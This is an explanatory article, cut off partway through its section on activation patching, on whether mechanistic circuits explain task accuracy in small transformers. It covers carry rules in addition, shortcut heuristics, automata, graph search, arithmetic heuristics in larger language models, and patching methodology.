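# Do mechanistic circuits explain task accuracy in small transformers?

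## What it would mean for a circuit to explain accuracy

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind modern language models. Training adjusts its numerical weights until its outputs fit the training data, but nobody chooses the method the trained network uses to turn inputs into outputs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover that method by examining and altering the network's activations, which are the intermediate numbers it computes. They usually explain how a network does a task by proposing a circuit, a subset of the network's components and the connections between them that carries out the task.

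Suppose a small transformer adds numbers with near-perfect accuracy, and a researcher finds a circuit inside it that appears to perform addition. Whether the model is accurate because of the circuit depends on what "because of" means, and each possible meaning requires quite different evidence.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which may be words, word fragments, digits or symbols. It first looks up a vector for each token, the embedding. From then on it keeps one running vector per position, and each layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, but every component takes its input from the stream and adds its output back. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026),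 in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the work of layer $\ell$ as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream entering the layer, $\mathrm{Attn}_\ell$ is the combined output of the layer's attention heads, and $\mathrm{MLP}_\ell$ is the output of a block called a multi-layer perceptron.

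Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions. At position $t$, a head computes a query vector $W_Q h_t$ and compares it with a key vector $W_K h_s$ at every position $s$ up to $t$. The comparison gives a set of weights $A_{t,s}$ that add up to one:

$$A_{t,s} = \mathrm{softmax}_s\!\left(\frac{(W_Q h_t)\cdot(W_K h_s)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right), \qquad \text{output at } t = \sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}\, W_O W_V h_s.$$

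Softmax exponentiates each score in a list and divides by the total, and $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the query and key vectors. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine which positions get weight, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what the head copies from them. Elhage and colleagues treat these as two separable operations. For a given attention weight, a source token has the same effect on the output whichever position attends to it.

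The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

After the last layer, an unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the vector at the final position into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's top prediction. Because the final vector is a sum, the logits are also a sum, apart from a rescaling step that the equations above leave out. Every head and MLP therefore contributes directly to each logit. A component can also contribute indirectly by changing what later components receive, and this indirect effect alone can make it important.

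The standard example is induction, in which a model finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with the text "Mr D urs ley was thin and bold. Mr D", where the next token should be "urs". A head in the first layer copies into the position of "urs" the information that the preceding token was "D". A head in the second layer, working at the final "D", attends to that position and raises the logit of "urs". The first head thus affects the prediction by changing where the second head attends. Elhage and colleagues found such induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers, as expected, since a one-layer model has no earlier head to supply the information about the preceding token.

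### Circuits, shortcuts and scores

In the "Mr D urs ley" example, the previous-token head in the first layer, the induction head in the second layer and the connection between them form a circuit. The term comes from research on image models. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied the image classifier InceptionV1 and used "circuit" for a set of features, such as detectors for curves at different angles, together with the weights that connect them. They also proposed that similar circuits form across models and tasks, a claim they labelled speculative. Elhage and colleagues applied the approach to transformers in December 2021, beginning with models of at most two layers and no MLPs because they had had much less success understanding MLPs. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues studied induction heads in larger language models, and Wang and colleagues described a circuit for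 indirect object identification, the task of supplying the right name at the end of a sentence. By then, according to Rai and colleagues, researchers had widened the definition of a circuit to allow whole heads and MLP layers as nodes, as well as features.

Researchers still disagree on whether a circuit must, by definition, be sufficient for a behaviour. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines a circuit as a minimal sufficient set of connections, meaning that the behaviour survives when one ablates all the others by replacing their contributions with fixed values. Under that definition, a set of connections that fails the test is not a circuit. In the looser sense, a circuit is a proposal that may or may not be sufficient, which is more useful when testing whether the proposal is right.

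The main alternative to a proposed circuit is usually a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers on many inputs but omits part of what the task requires. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) built a task around one, in which transformers classify strings of parentheses as valid or invalid. The full rule, Nested, requires equal numbers of opening and closing marks, and the closing marks must never outnumber the opening ones when the string is read from the left. The shortcut, Equal-Count, checks only the totals. The string `())(` passes Equal-Count but fails Nested. Li and colleagues excluded all such strings from the training data, so a model can score 100% on data like its training set using either rule.

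A subtask test, a set of inputs chosen to check one step of the task, can miss the shortcut if its inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. For example, one could test whether a model notices order by using strings that begin with a closing mark, all of which are invalid. But if each string in the training distribution satisfies both rules or neither, these strings also have unequal totals, and a model that only counts gets every one right. To separate the rules, a test must include strings like `())(`, which has equal totals but the wrong order. Such strings are out-of-distribution, meaning that training left out that kind of input.

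The rule a model learns can depend on its seed, the random starting point of a training run. Li and colleagues trained 270 models, with 15 runs for each of 18 combinations of settings (five seeds for the initial weights times three for the order of the data). All 270 reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings similar to the training strings. On strings where the rules disagree, some models followed Nested, others followed Equal-Count, and a small group relied on the first symbol alone.

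Accuracy also differs from two measures often used in its place. Here $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, $y$ is the right answer, and $w$ is a particular wrong answer.

- Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the model's chosen answer is right. For a one-token answer, that means $z_y$ is the largest logit.
- The likelihood of the right answer is the probability the model gives it, $p_y = e^{z_y} / \sum_v e^{z_v}$. Training usually minimises the average of $-\log p_y$, known as the loss.
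- The logit difference is $z_y - z_w$, which equals $\log(p_y/p_w)$. It compares the right answer with one rival and ignores the rest of the vocabulary.

A circuit that accounts for most of a logit difference may or may not account for accuracy, so accuracy has to be checked separately. Suppose a model has only two possible answers and a logit difference of 5, which gives the right answer a probability of 0.993. If ablating a head cuts the difference to 1, four fifths of the logit difference is gone and the probability falls to 0.73, but the answer is still right and accuracy is unchanged. On an input where the difference started at 0.1, a much smaller disturbance would flip the answer. With a larger vocabulary, an intervention could also leave $z_y - z_w$ unchanged while making some third token the top prediction.

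### Three claims

The statement that a circuit explains a model's accuracy can mean any of the following:

1. The circuit is present in the model.
2. The model's right answers depend on the circuit.
3. Differences in the circuit account for differences in accuracy, either between models or between inputs.

A test score alone can't show which mechanism a model uses, whether its accuracy depends on that mechanism, or why its accuracy differs from another model's. A counting model and a nesting model, for example, get the same score on Li and colleagues' ordinary strings. The score also comes from the intact model, while testing dependence requires changing part of it. If two models' scores differ, the scores don't explain why. Subtask tests usefully narrow down the rules a model could be following, but they also produce only scores, so they have the same limits.

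Testing the first claim requires looking inside the model. Researchers inspect its weights and attention patterns, or train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some fact (say, whether a digit pair produces a carry) from the activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) summarises experiments from 2021 that removed a property from a model's representations and measured how its behaviour changed. How well a probe could read the property did not correlate with how much the property mattered to the task.

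Probes can mislead in both directions about which activations affect a model's answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines vision transformers that count objects in images. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from activations at the objects' positions, but replacing those activations with ones from another image no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, the same kind of swap changed answers even though probes recovered little about the count.

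Testing the second claim therefore requires interventions, such as ablation or activation patching, which replaces an activation with its value from another input. A set of components is necessary if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if it alone preserves the behaviour. Neither property means much without a limit on the set's size, since the whole model is trivially necessary and sufficient for everything it does (*Bigram Subnetworks*, 2025). Comparing the set with random sets of the same size also helps. In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) kept 48 of the 152 nodes in a five-digit addition model, replaced the rest with their average values, and retained 94% of the model's accuracy, whereas keeping 48 random nodes retained none. This is good evidence that accuracy depends on the chosen nodes, though it comes from a single seed,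 and a harsher form of ablation reduced the 94% to 62%.

A model's correct answers can depend on a circuit that does not perform the intended task. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025) describes a small transformer with perfect training performance on a task meant to require transitive inference (if A outranks B and B outranks C, then A outranks C). The model had learned an induction circuit, which matched and copied the neighbouring pairs it was shown. Most of its heads mattered to the predictions in proportion to how strongly they performed induction. The correct answers therefore depended on the circuit, but the circuit implemented a shortcut, and the model could not make the transitive inference.

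The third claim is the most demanding because it needs variation. Something that is the same in every model can't account for a difference between them. Quirke and colleagues found the same circuit skeleton in all 27 of their accurate addition and mixed addition-subtraction models, but this leaves open whether less accurate models lack it. Testing the claim requires measuring the circuit in models (or on inputs) that succeed and in others that fail, then checking whether the circuit differs in ways that match the errors. An earlier one-layer addition model provides a suggestive example. It had parts for single carries but none for carries that run through several digits, and it got the sums with those longer carries wrong. However, it also had fewer layers than its successors, so comparing it with them does not isolate the effect of the circuit.

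Elhage and colleagues give an example of how a circuit can help explain why a model gets some inputs wrong and not others. In a one-layer attention-only model, separate matrices determine where a head attends and what it copies, so a head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The mechanism therefore predicts which mistakes the model is more likely to make. Elhage and colleagues did not measure how much these mistakes reduce performance, so even this example does not explain an accuracy figure.

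A correlation across models is not enough to establish the third claim either, if "account for" is meant causally, because what is measured can predict behaviour well without causing it. Li and colleagues could usually predict that a model would follow Nested from heads whose attention tracked violations of the nesting rule. But when they ablated such heads, they found that some types had been suppressing the rule they predicted.

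### Why researchers use small models

Most of the evidence on these claims comes from models with a few layers, which researchers chose deliberately. On a synthetic task such as addition or parenthesis matching, a short program can compute the right answer to any input. Researchers also know at least one exact algorithm, and often the likely shortcuts, so they can pick inputs on which these give different answers. They can't assume that a trained model uses the known algorithm, since it may have found another valid one. Memorisation is also easier to rule out. There are $10^{10}$ five-digit addition questions, and Quirke and colleagues trained models of about 10 million parameters on fresh examples at every step, so a model that gets fewer than ten questions in a million wrong can't be relying on memorised answers.

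Training compute matters most for the third claim. Most of the arithmetic models trained in under an hour on a single GPU, so one group could train 46 of them and Li and colleagues could train 270. Nobody can retrain a frontier language model hundreds of times to see which circuits vary with the random seed.

Circuits from toy models also tend to have fewer superfluous connections. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) applies statistical tests to six published circuits. Two circuits from toy transformers, one for induction and one for completing program documentation, passed a strict test for superfluous connections, while the circuits for indirect object identification and "greater than" comparisons did not. This makes small models useful for developing methods, but it is also a reason to doubt that success there carries over to larger models.

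How far findings from small transformers carry over to larger models depends on whether Olah and colleagues were right that similar circuits form across models. Rai and colleagues note that if they were wrong, each new model and task needs its own investigation. The evidence on arithmetic weighs against direct transfer. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a far larger production model from Anthropic, adds by combining lookup tables with an estimate of the size of the answer, so Quirke and colleagues do not claim that their circuits exist in frontier models. The evidence on induction is more encouraging. Barez and colleagues say the core principle persists in larger models, although the mechanism grows more complicated. They also note that most circuit-finding methods explain the choice of a single token, whereas large models now do much of their work over long stretches of generated text.

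## The computation a task requires and the shortcuts that pass its tests

To check whether a model performs the computation a task requires, we first have to write that computation down. The required computation is the information that any method must combine to answer every input correctly, though different algorithms may combine it in different orders. We can then often list rules that leave out part of this information, calculate each rule's accuracy, and find the inputs on which it would fail. Addition is simple enough to do all of this by hand.

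### Adding from left to right

People add from the right and carry as they go. A transformer that writes its answer in the usual order can't do that, because it has to produce the highest digit first, and that digit can depend on every digit in the question. With answers padded to four digits, 555 + 444 is 0999 and 555 + 445 is 1000, so raising the last digit of the second number by one changes every digit of the answer.

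Quirke and colleagues divide the computation into subtasks. Number the digit positions from the right, starting at 0, and let $D_n$ and $D'_n$ be the two digits at position $n$. Base add (SA) is the last digit of the pair's sum, and simple carry (SC) records whether the pair produces a carry by itself:

$$SA_n = (D_n + D'_n) \bmod 10, \qquad SC_n = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } D_n + D'_n \ge 10 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

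SC is not enough, because a pair that sums to 9 produces a carry if it receives one and not otherwise. The three-valued carry (ST) therefore has a third value, U, for "uncertain":

$$ST_n = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } D_n + D'_n \le 8 \\ 1 & \text{if } D_n + D'_n \ge 10 \\ U & \text{if } D_n + D'_n = 9. \end{cases}$$

At position 0 a sum of 9 counts as 0, since nothing can carry into the units. A rule called TriAdd then combines the value $X$ from a higher position with the value $Y$ from a lower one:

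$$\mathrm{TriAdd}(0, Y) = 0, \qquad \mathrm{TriAdd}(1, Y) = 1, \qquad \mathrm{TriAdd}(U, Y) = Y.$$

The higher position thus settles the matter unless it is uncertain, in which case the lower one does.

Repeated use of TriAdd gives the resolved carry (SV), which is the carry that actually leaves a position:

$$SV_0 = ST_0, \quad SV_1 = \mathrm{TriAdd}(ST_1, ST_0), \quad SV_2 = \mathrm{TriAdd}(\mathrm{TriAdd}(ST_2, ST_1), ST_0),$$

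and so on. Because $ST_0$ is never U, no resolved carry is U either. The units digit of the answer is $SA_0$, every later digit is $A_n = (SA_n + SV_{n-1}) \bmod 10$, and the extra digit at the front is the last resolved carry.

The carry out of a position depends on the nearest pair, at that position or to its right, that does not sum to 9. If that pair sums to 10 or more, there is a carry. Any correct method must use this information, whether or not it uses TriAdd. TriAdd gives the same result however the pairs are grouped, so a model can combine neighbouring pairs early and finish later.

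Here is the calculation for 555 + 446, with the answers that two incomplete rules would give:

| | Thousands | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit pair | | 5 + 4 | 5 + 4 | 5 + 6 |
| SA | | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| SC | | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ST | | U | U | 1 |
| SV | | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Answer when carries come from one digit back | 0 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Answer when carries come from up to two digits back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

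### How well an incomplete carry rule scores

The simplest shortcut replaces $SV_{n-1}$ in the full rule with $SC_{n-1}$. It checks whether the digit pair one place to the right produces a carry by itself and ignores everything further right. Quirke and colleagues attribute this rule to the earlier one-layer addition model and give 0901 as its answer to 555 + 446. The tens digit is correct because the units pair carries by itself. The hundreds digit stays at 9 because the tens pair sums to 9 and so has an SC of 0.

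It is easy to calculate how often this rule would be right on random five-digit sums. Of the 100 possible digit pairs, 45 sum to 10 or more, 10 sum to exactly 9, and 45 sum to 8 or less. Let $c_n$ be the probability that position $n$ really produces a carry. Then $c_0 = 0.45$ and $c_n = 0.45 + 0.1\,c_{n-1}$, which gives 0.495, 0.4995 and 0.49995 for the next three positions. The shortcut gets $A_n$ wrong exactly when the pair one digit back sums to 9 and receives a carry, which has probability $0.1\,c_{n-2}$. The two lowest answer digits are always right. The expected number of wrong digits among the other four is

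$$0.045 + 0.0495 + 0.04995 + 0.049995 \approx 0.194.$$

Spread over six answer digits, that is an error rate of 3.2%, so the rule gets 96.8% of digits right.

A whole answer is wrong if, anywhere in the sum, a pair that carries by itself has a pair summing to 9 directly to its left. Let $g_k$ be the probability that this does not happen among the first $k$ pairs. Then $g_0 = g_1 = 1$ and

$$g_k = g_{k-1} - 0.45 \times 0.1 \times g_{k-2},$$

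which gives 0.955, 0.910, 0.867 and finally $g_5 = 0.826$. A rule that omits the hardest part of addition would get 82.6% of whole answers right. The same method gives the scores of rules that check more digits:

| Digits checked for a carry | Answer digits right | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.3% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 96.8% | 82.6% |
| 2 | 99.76% | 98.65% |
| 3 | 99.98% | 99.91% |
| 4 | 99.999% | 99.9955% |
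| 5 | 100% | 100% |

These scores cast doubt on the one-digit description of the one-layer model. Quirke and colleagues trained such a model and counted 12,621 wrong answers in a million, an accuracy of 98.7%. That is far above the score for a rule that checks one digit and very close to the score for a rule that checks two. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023), the original study of the one-layer design, also describes a two-digit rule. Its model handled 45 + 55, where the carry passes through one 9, but had high loss on 445 + 555, where it passes through two. The paper's pseudocode would give 0001 for 555 + 446, so the answer 0901 probably illustrates a simpler rule than the one the model learned.

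The two-digit limit fits what Quirke and Barez found inside the model. To produce a middle digit of the answer, one attention head reads that digit's own pair, another reads the pair one digit back, and a third reads the pair two digits back. The MLP then has to combine ten possible values of SA, three possible states of the neighbouring pair (carry, 9 or neither), and two of the pair beyond it. Quirke and Barez think the MLP has memorised all 60 combinations, though they did not prove it experimentally. When they ablated the base-add head by replacing its output with its average, the loss on carry-free questions rose from 0.05 to 3.7. Ablating either of the other heads in the same way raised it only to 0.08.

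If the million test questions were uniformly random, the two-digit rule would predict 13,500 errors, slightly more than the 12,621 observed. The model may do a little better than the rule on the leading digits of the answer, though Quirke and Barez did not work out how. They saw it use more attention there than their rule needs.

### The missing test, and what enrichment changes

The one-digit rule passes every test of base add, because those tests use sums without carries. It also passes every test of a single carry, such as 045 + 046 = 091, because the carry ends at the next digit. It fails whenever a carry has to pass through a pair of digits that sums to 9 to reach another digit. The subtask tests therefore also need to cover these carries, with separate cases for each number of 9s the carry passes through. Testing only sums like 45 + 55 would catch the one-digit rule but not the two-digit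 rule. For five-digit sums, the cases have to go up to 44445 + 55555, where the carry passes through four 9s.

A random test set is a poor way to test rare cases. In five-digit addition, a carry passes through four digit pairs that each sum to 9 in about 45 of every million random questions, so a test of 1,000 random questions has a 96% chance of including none.

The same rarity affects training, because training lowers the average loss. On random sums, a rule that checks all five digits gets only 45 more answers in a million right than one that checks four. To make difficult cases more common, Quirke and colleagues enriched 60% of the training data with them. For addition, they altered a random subset of the digits in one of the two numbers so that those positions summed to 9.

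If the generator alters half of the positions, 55% of digit pairs sum to 9 and 22.5% carry by themselves. On these sums, the one-digit rule's score falls from 82.6% to 55.1%, and the two-digit rule's from 98.65% to 79.6%. Carries through four 9s rise from 45 in a million to about one in 49. The shortcuts describe addition no better or worse than before, but a model that uses them now has a large loss that further training can reduce.

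The same remedy worked for other rare cases. An early subtraction model answered −000000 instead of +000000 when both numbers were equal. This error is unsurprising, since only one in a million random six-digit questions has equal numbers. Quirke and colleagues raised the frequency of such questions to 0.6%.

Enriching the training data with more cascades made the one-layer model train faster but did not lower its final loss. Using four or five attention heads in the single layer did not help, and neither did two layers with two heads each. The smallest design that worked had two layers with three heads each, and with the same seed as the one-layer model it made no errors in a million five-digit sums. A second layer can combine information that the first has gathered from several pairs, which a long carry requires. The comparison shows that the extra capacity was necessary, but not how well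 two layers would have done on plain random sums. Determining whether the accurate models compute SV would require causal tests of their internals.

*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) shows that training on examples beyond a model's capacity can be harmful. The task is to decide whether a path connects two points in a graph. Ye and colleagues proved that a simplified transformer with $L$ layers can solve it for graphs of diameter up to $3^L$, where the diameter is the length of the longest shortest path between any two points. Training on graphs within that limit pushes the model towards the exact algorithm, while training on graphs beyond it pushes the model towards a heuristic based on how many connections each point has. When they restricted the training data to graphs within the model's capacity, both simplified and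 standard transformers learned the exact algorithm. Adding hard cases to the training data is therefore good advice only while the model can solve them.

### Automata

Carrying in addition is an example of a finite automaton, a system that has a finite number of states and updates its state with each input. The state is the carry, 0 or 1, and each pair of digits, read from the right, sets it to 0, sets it to 1 or leaves it unchanged. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, to output the sequence of states for random inputs of length 100. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same kind. Memorisation can't explain this, because training used at most a million sequences, and even a two-symbol alphabet allows $2^{100}$ sequences of that length.

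The models had at most 16 layers, so they also could not have worked through 100 updates at one update per layer. Liu and colleagues call any solution whose depth grows more slowly than the sequence a "shortcut". The word has a different sense here, because such a solution can be correct on every input. They proved that every finite automaton has a shortcut whose depth is proportional to the logarithm of the sequence length. The construction combines neighbouring transitions into larger ones, much as TriAdd combines neighbouring carries.

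The models learned less reliable solutions than the theory allows. Parity, for example, is the task of saying whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. One layer is enough in principle, because attention can gather the count of 1s and the MLP can turn the count into "odd" or "even". But the MLP has to learn the right output for each count separately, and about 99.8% of random 100-bit strings contain between 35 and 65 1s. A model could be wrong about strings with 20 or 80 1s and lose almost no accuracy on a test of random strings.

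Liu and colleagues therefore changed the proportion of 1s in the test strings. Accuracy fell as the proportion moved away from the one half used in training, and it was lower on strings with unusual counts of 1s. It also dropped sharply on strings longer than those in training. A recurrent network, which updates one state at a time, stayed perfectly accurate on all these tests. A transformer did too when it was trained to write out intermediate states while attending mainly to recent tokens, so the architecture is capable of the task.

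Liu and colleagues suggest counting as one possible explanation for these errors, based on the pattern of wrong answers. It is plausible, but confirming it would require finding the count inside the model and changing it.

### Search and unseen combinations

The training distribution alone can determine whether a model learns the general method for graph search. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) gave six-layer transformers a list of one-way connections between points, along with a start and a goal, and asked for the next point on a path to the goal. They measured difficulty by lookahead, roughly the number of steps one must search from the start to tell the right branch from the wrong ones. In graphs with randomly placed connections, the lookahead is usually one or two, and larger values are exponentially rarer, so a model can do well with very little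 searching.

Saparov and colleagues compared this "naive" training distribution with a "balanced" one, in which every lookahead up to 20 was equally common and simple heuristics didn't work. Each model trained on 883 million examples with at most 41 points. The naively trained model had low accuracy at larger lookaheads, including some, such as five, that occurred in its training data. The balanced model was nearly perfect on every test distribution. Since the two models had the same architecture, a lack of capacity can't explain the naive model's failure.

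They then looked for the method that the balanced model used. They hypothesized that each point's vector stores a set of points reachable from that point, and that each layer merges these sets. If A reaches B and B reaches C, the merge records that A reaches C, so the distance covered can double at every layer. To test this, they altered individual attention weights, marked those that affected the output, and checked whether a chain of merges connected the whole path to the answer. When they repeated this analysis on 2,000 inputs, they found the merging algorithm in almost all examples for the trained models but did not find it in an untrained model.

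This analysis also helps explain why a model trained on lookaheads up to 12 managed 13 and 14 but nothing beyond. If every layer doubled the distance covered, six layers would reach 64 steps. But many of the model's merges did not join the largest sets available, and training never required them to. A model can therefore have a recognisable algorithm and still carry it out little further than its training required. Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that the model may also use other heuristics alongside merging on some inputs.

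A test can also use a combination of familiar parts that was left out of training. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, trained a two-layer model on chains of two operations on integers, drawn from seven operations such as XOR, AND and left shift. The model could infer the two operations from the numbers in each example and had to apply them to a new case. Each training run included 48 of the 49 possible pairs. For four held-out pairs that Gray examined closely, average accuracy on the missing pair ranged from 28% to 73%.

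A model that had fully learned the seven operations and a general way of combining them should have handled the missing pair as well as any other. By contrast, a nearest-neighbour method, which copies the answer from similar training examples, scored 0%. The transformer had evidently learned something reusable but not the whole rule, and testing only the 48 familiar pairs could not have measured how much of the rule it lacked.

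Gray's other experiment hid a single entry of a rule. The model predicted rows of binary cells in which each new cell is the XOR of three old ones (1 if an odd number of them are 1). The rule has eight entries, one for each pattern of three cells, and training never scored the model's output for one of them. Wrong guesses still mattered because the model predicted four steps in a row, and an error at a hidden cell caused errors in nearby cells at later steps. With 50 passes through the data, 8 of 80 runs recovered the hidden entry. Of 60 runs with 220 passes, on patterns that had failed at first, 47 recovered it. For two of the eight patterns, some runs learned a consistent alternative rule instead.

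Gray's main conclusion is that transformers can learn a rule entry they were never directly taught. The experiment also shows that training can penalise a wrong rule indirectly. When Gray trained models to predict only one step of a related rule, so that errors had no later consequences, none of the ten runs recovered the hidden entries.

### Heuristics in larger language models

The models discussed so far were small and trained on one task. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied arithmetic in four general-purpose language models with about 6 to 70 billion parameters. Most of their detailed results concern Llama3-8B, which represents every number from 0 to 1,000 as one token. They gave the model short problems such as 226 − 68 and used only those it answered correctly.

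Using activation patching, they found a circuit made up of a few attention heads and most of the MLPs. When they replaced all activations outside the circuit with their averages, the circuit kept 96% of the full model's performance, measured by the normalised logit of the right answer. They then examined individual neurons, which are the single numbers inside an MLP. For each operation, about 200 neurons per layer (roughly 1.5% of the total) in the middle and late layers were enough for high faithfulness.

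Many of these neurons responded to simple numerical patterns. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raised the logits of numbers in that range. Others responded when an operand was even or was in a certain range. Nikankin and colleagues classified 91% of the important neurons into such types, counting a neuron as a match if its activity overlapped enough with the expected pattern. They concluded that the model solves arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many weak rules whose contributions add up to the right answer.

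The ablations support this account by giving good causal evidence that the model uses these neurons. Removing all neurons of one type lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on the problems to which that type applied, and by less on other problems. Removing neurons chosen to match a particular problem lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons from heuristics that did not apply to it. The labels are less certain, because Nikankin and colleagues chose the categories by looking at activation patterns, and a neuron can fit a category without responding to every problem in it.

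Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 right answers with 50 wrong ones and found that the wrong ones had more applicable heuristic neurons on average, so the mistakes were not due to a shortage of heuristics. In the wrong answers, though, those neurons gave less total support to the correct number. The difference was small, so it explains the direction of the errors better than it predicts any particular error.

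Tokenization also limits how directly this result can be compared with those from the addition models. When one token represents a whole three-digit number, the model never receives the digits separately, so a digit-by-digit carry algorithm is much less natural. Nikankin and colleagues note that models with single-digit tokens might lead to different conclusions.

Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024), in *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, studied addition in Gemma-2-2b, a model with about two billion parameters. They divided addition into 64 classes by the number of digits in each operand and measured which attention heads mattered for each class. The important heads differed markedly between sums with operands of equal length, sums with a one-digit operand, and the rest. This suggests that testing the model on one length of number may reveal little about the mechanism it uses for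 another. The result does not establish that the model has several addition algorithms, because they patched only attention heads and did not work out what the different sets of heads compute.

### Whether enough shortcuts amount to an algorithm

Nikankin and colleagues contrast a bag of heuristics with an algorithm. One can reasonably object to this contrast, because a procedure that gives the right answer to every input is an algorithm, however many special cases it contains. Among the carry rules, for example, those that check too few digits are shortcuts, but the rule that checks five is exact for five-digit sums.

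Weak rules can also combine to give the exact answer to a subtraction problem, even if none of them performs subtraction. Suppose one rule places the answer to 226 − 68 between 150 and 180, a second gives its last digit as 8, and a third gives its remainder when divided by 3 as 2. The first two rules leave 158, 168 and 178, and only 158 has the right remainder.

The objection is right about cases like these. If a set of rules jointly uses all the information the task requires and combines it correctly on every input, it performs the required computation and is not a shortcut, even if it looks untidy to a human reader. But Llama3-8B's heuristics don't meet this condition, because even combined they give some wrong answers within the range of numbers that Nikankin and colleagues tested.

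Whether a method is a shortcut also depends on the set of inputs, which a claim about a model ought to state. A parity model that has learned "odd" or "even" for each count of ones from 35 to 65 has an exact method for strings with counts in that range, but a shortcut for parity in general. Liu and colleagues make a similar point about their parallel solutions, which are valid computations but fail when a model has learned them only in part.

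The number of special cases also grows much faster than the number of TriAdd steps as sums get longer. The one-layer addition model needs 60 combinations to check two digits back. If a model listed every case separately, each further digit would triple that number, and checking 14 digits back would take about 32 million combinations. TriAdd needs only one more step per digit. A list of special cases can match a general rule on short inputs, but a small model soon runs out of room for it. This is one reason to expect that a small model with near-perfect accuracy on long sums has learned something more compact than a list, though it doesn't prove that the method is TriAdd.

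Finally, a model can contain a heuristic without depending on it for its accuracy. Quirke and colleagues found one in their models that both add and subtract. After reading only the first digit of the question, these models use the fact that an 8 or 9 makes a positive answer more likely. That guess is sometimes wrong, yet most of the six-digit models get fewer than ten answers in a million wrong, so later steps must usually override the wrong guesses. To learn which computation decides the answer, one has to change a single fact that the full computation needs, such as the units pair in 555 + 446, and trace the effect through the model. Finding the heuristic in the activations would not be enough.

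## Activation patching step by step

Activation patching is a standard way to trace a single fact through a model. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, break the method down into three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the original input, and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes an altered input, for which the right answer is different or missing.
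3. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted input again, but the researcher overwrites one activation with its saved clean value. The model then computes everything after that point as usual.

Let $m$ be a measure of how strongly the model favours the clean answer, such as its likelihood or a logit difference. The recovery is

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

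A recovery of 0 means that the patch made no difference, and a recovery of 1 means that it fully restored the clean result. Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run. The recovery is then $(2+4)/(4+4) = 0.75$. Recovery can also be below 0 or above 1. A negative recovery means that the patch pushed the model further from the clean answer than the corruption had.

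The researcher repeats the patched run for every activation of interest. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends starting with large pieces, such as the whole residual stream at one layer and position, before moving on to single heads or neurons.

### Choosing the corrupted input

Patching can only find activations that differ between the two inputs, so the choice of corrupted input determines what the experiment traces. Suppose we want to know where an addition model represents the carry from the units in 555 + 446 = 1001. Changing the second number to 444 removes the carry and gives 0999. But it also changes the last digit of the answer from 1 to 9, so a patch could move the output towards 1001 even if the patched activation doesn't represent the carry. A better corrupted input is 550 + 441 = 0991, because its units digits still give a last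 digit of 1 but don't produce a carry.

Patching between these two inputs would not show how the model recognises that it is supposed to add, because both require addition. Ablation is less selective. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) quantifies the difference exactly for a simplified model in which several components add to one score. If a component has weight $\beta$ and activation $a$, patching changes the score by $\beta(a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}})$, while ablating it in the corrupted run changes the score by $-\beta a_{\text{corrupted}}$. Patching a component that has the same large activation on both inputs therefore has no effect, while ablating it has a large one.

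Some researchers corrupt an input by adding random noise to a token's embedding instead of replacing the token. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. They used indirect object identification, a task in which the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They corrupted the second "John" either by replacing it with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer, or by adding noise to its embedding.

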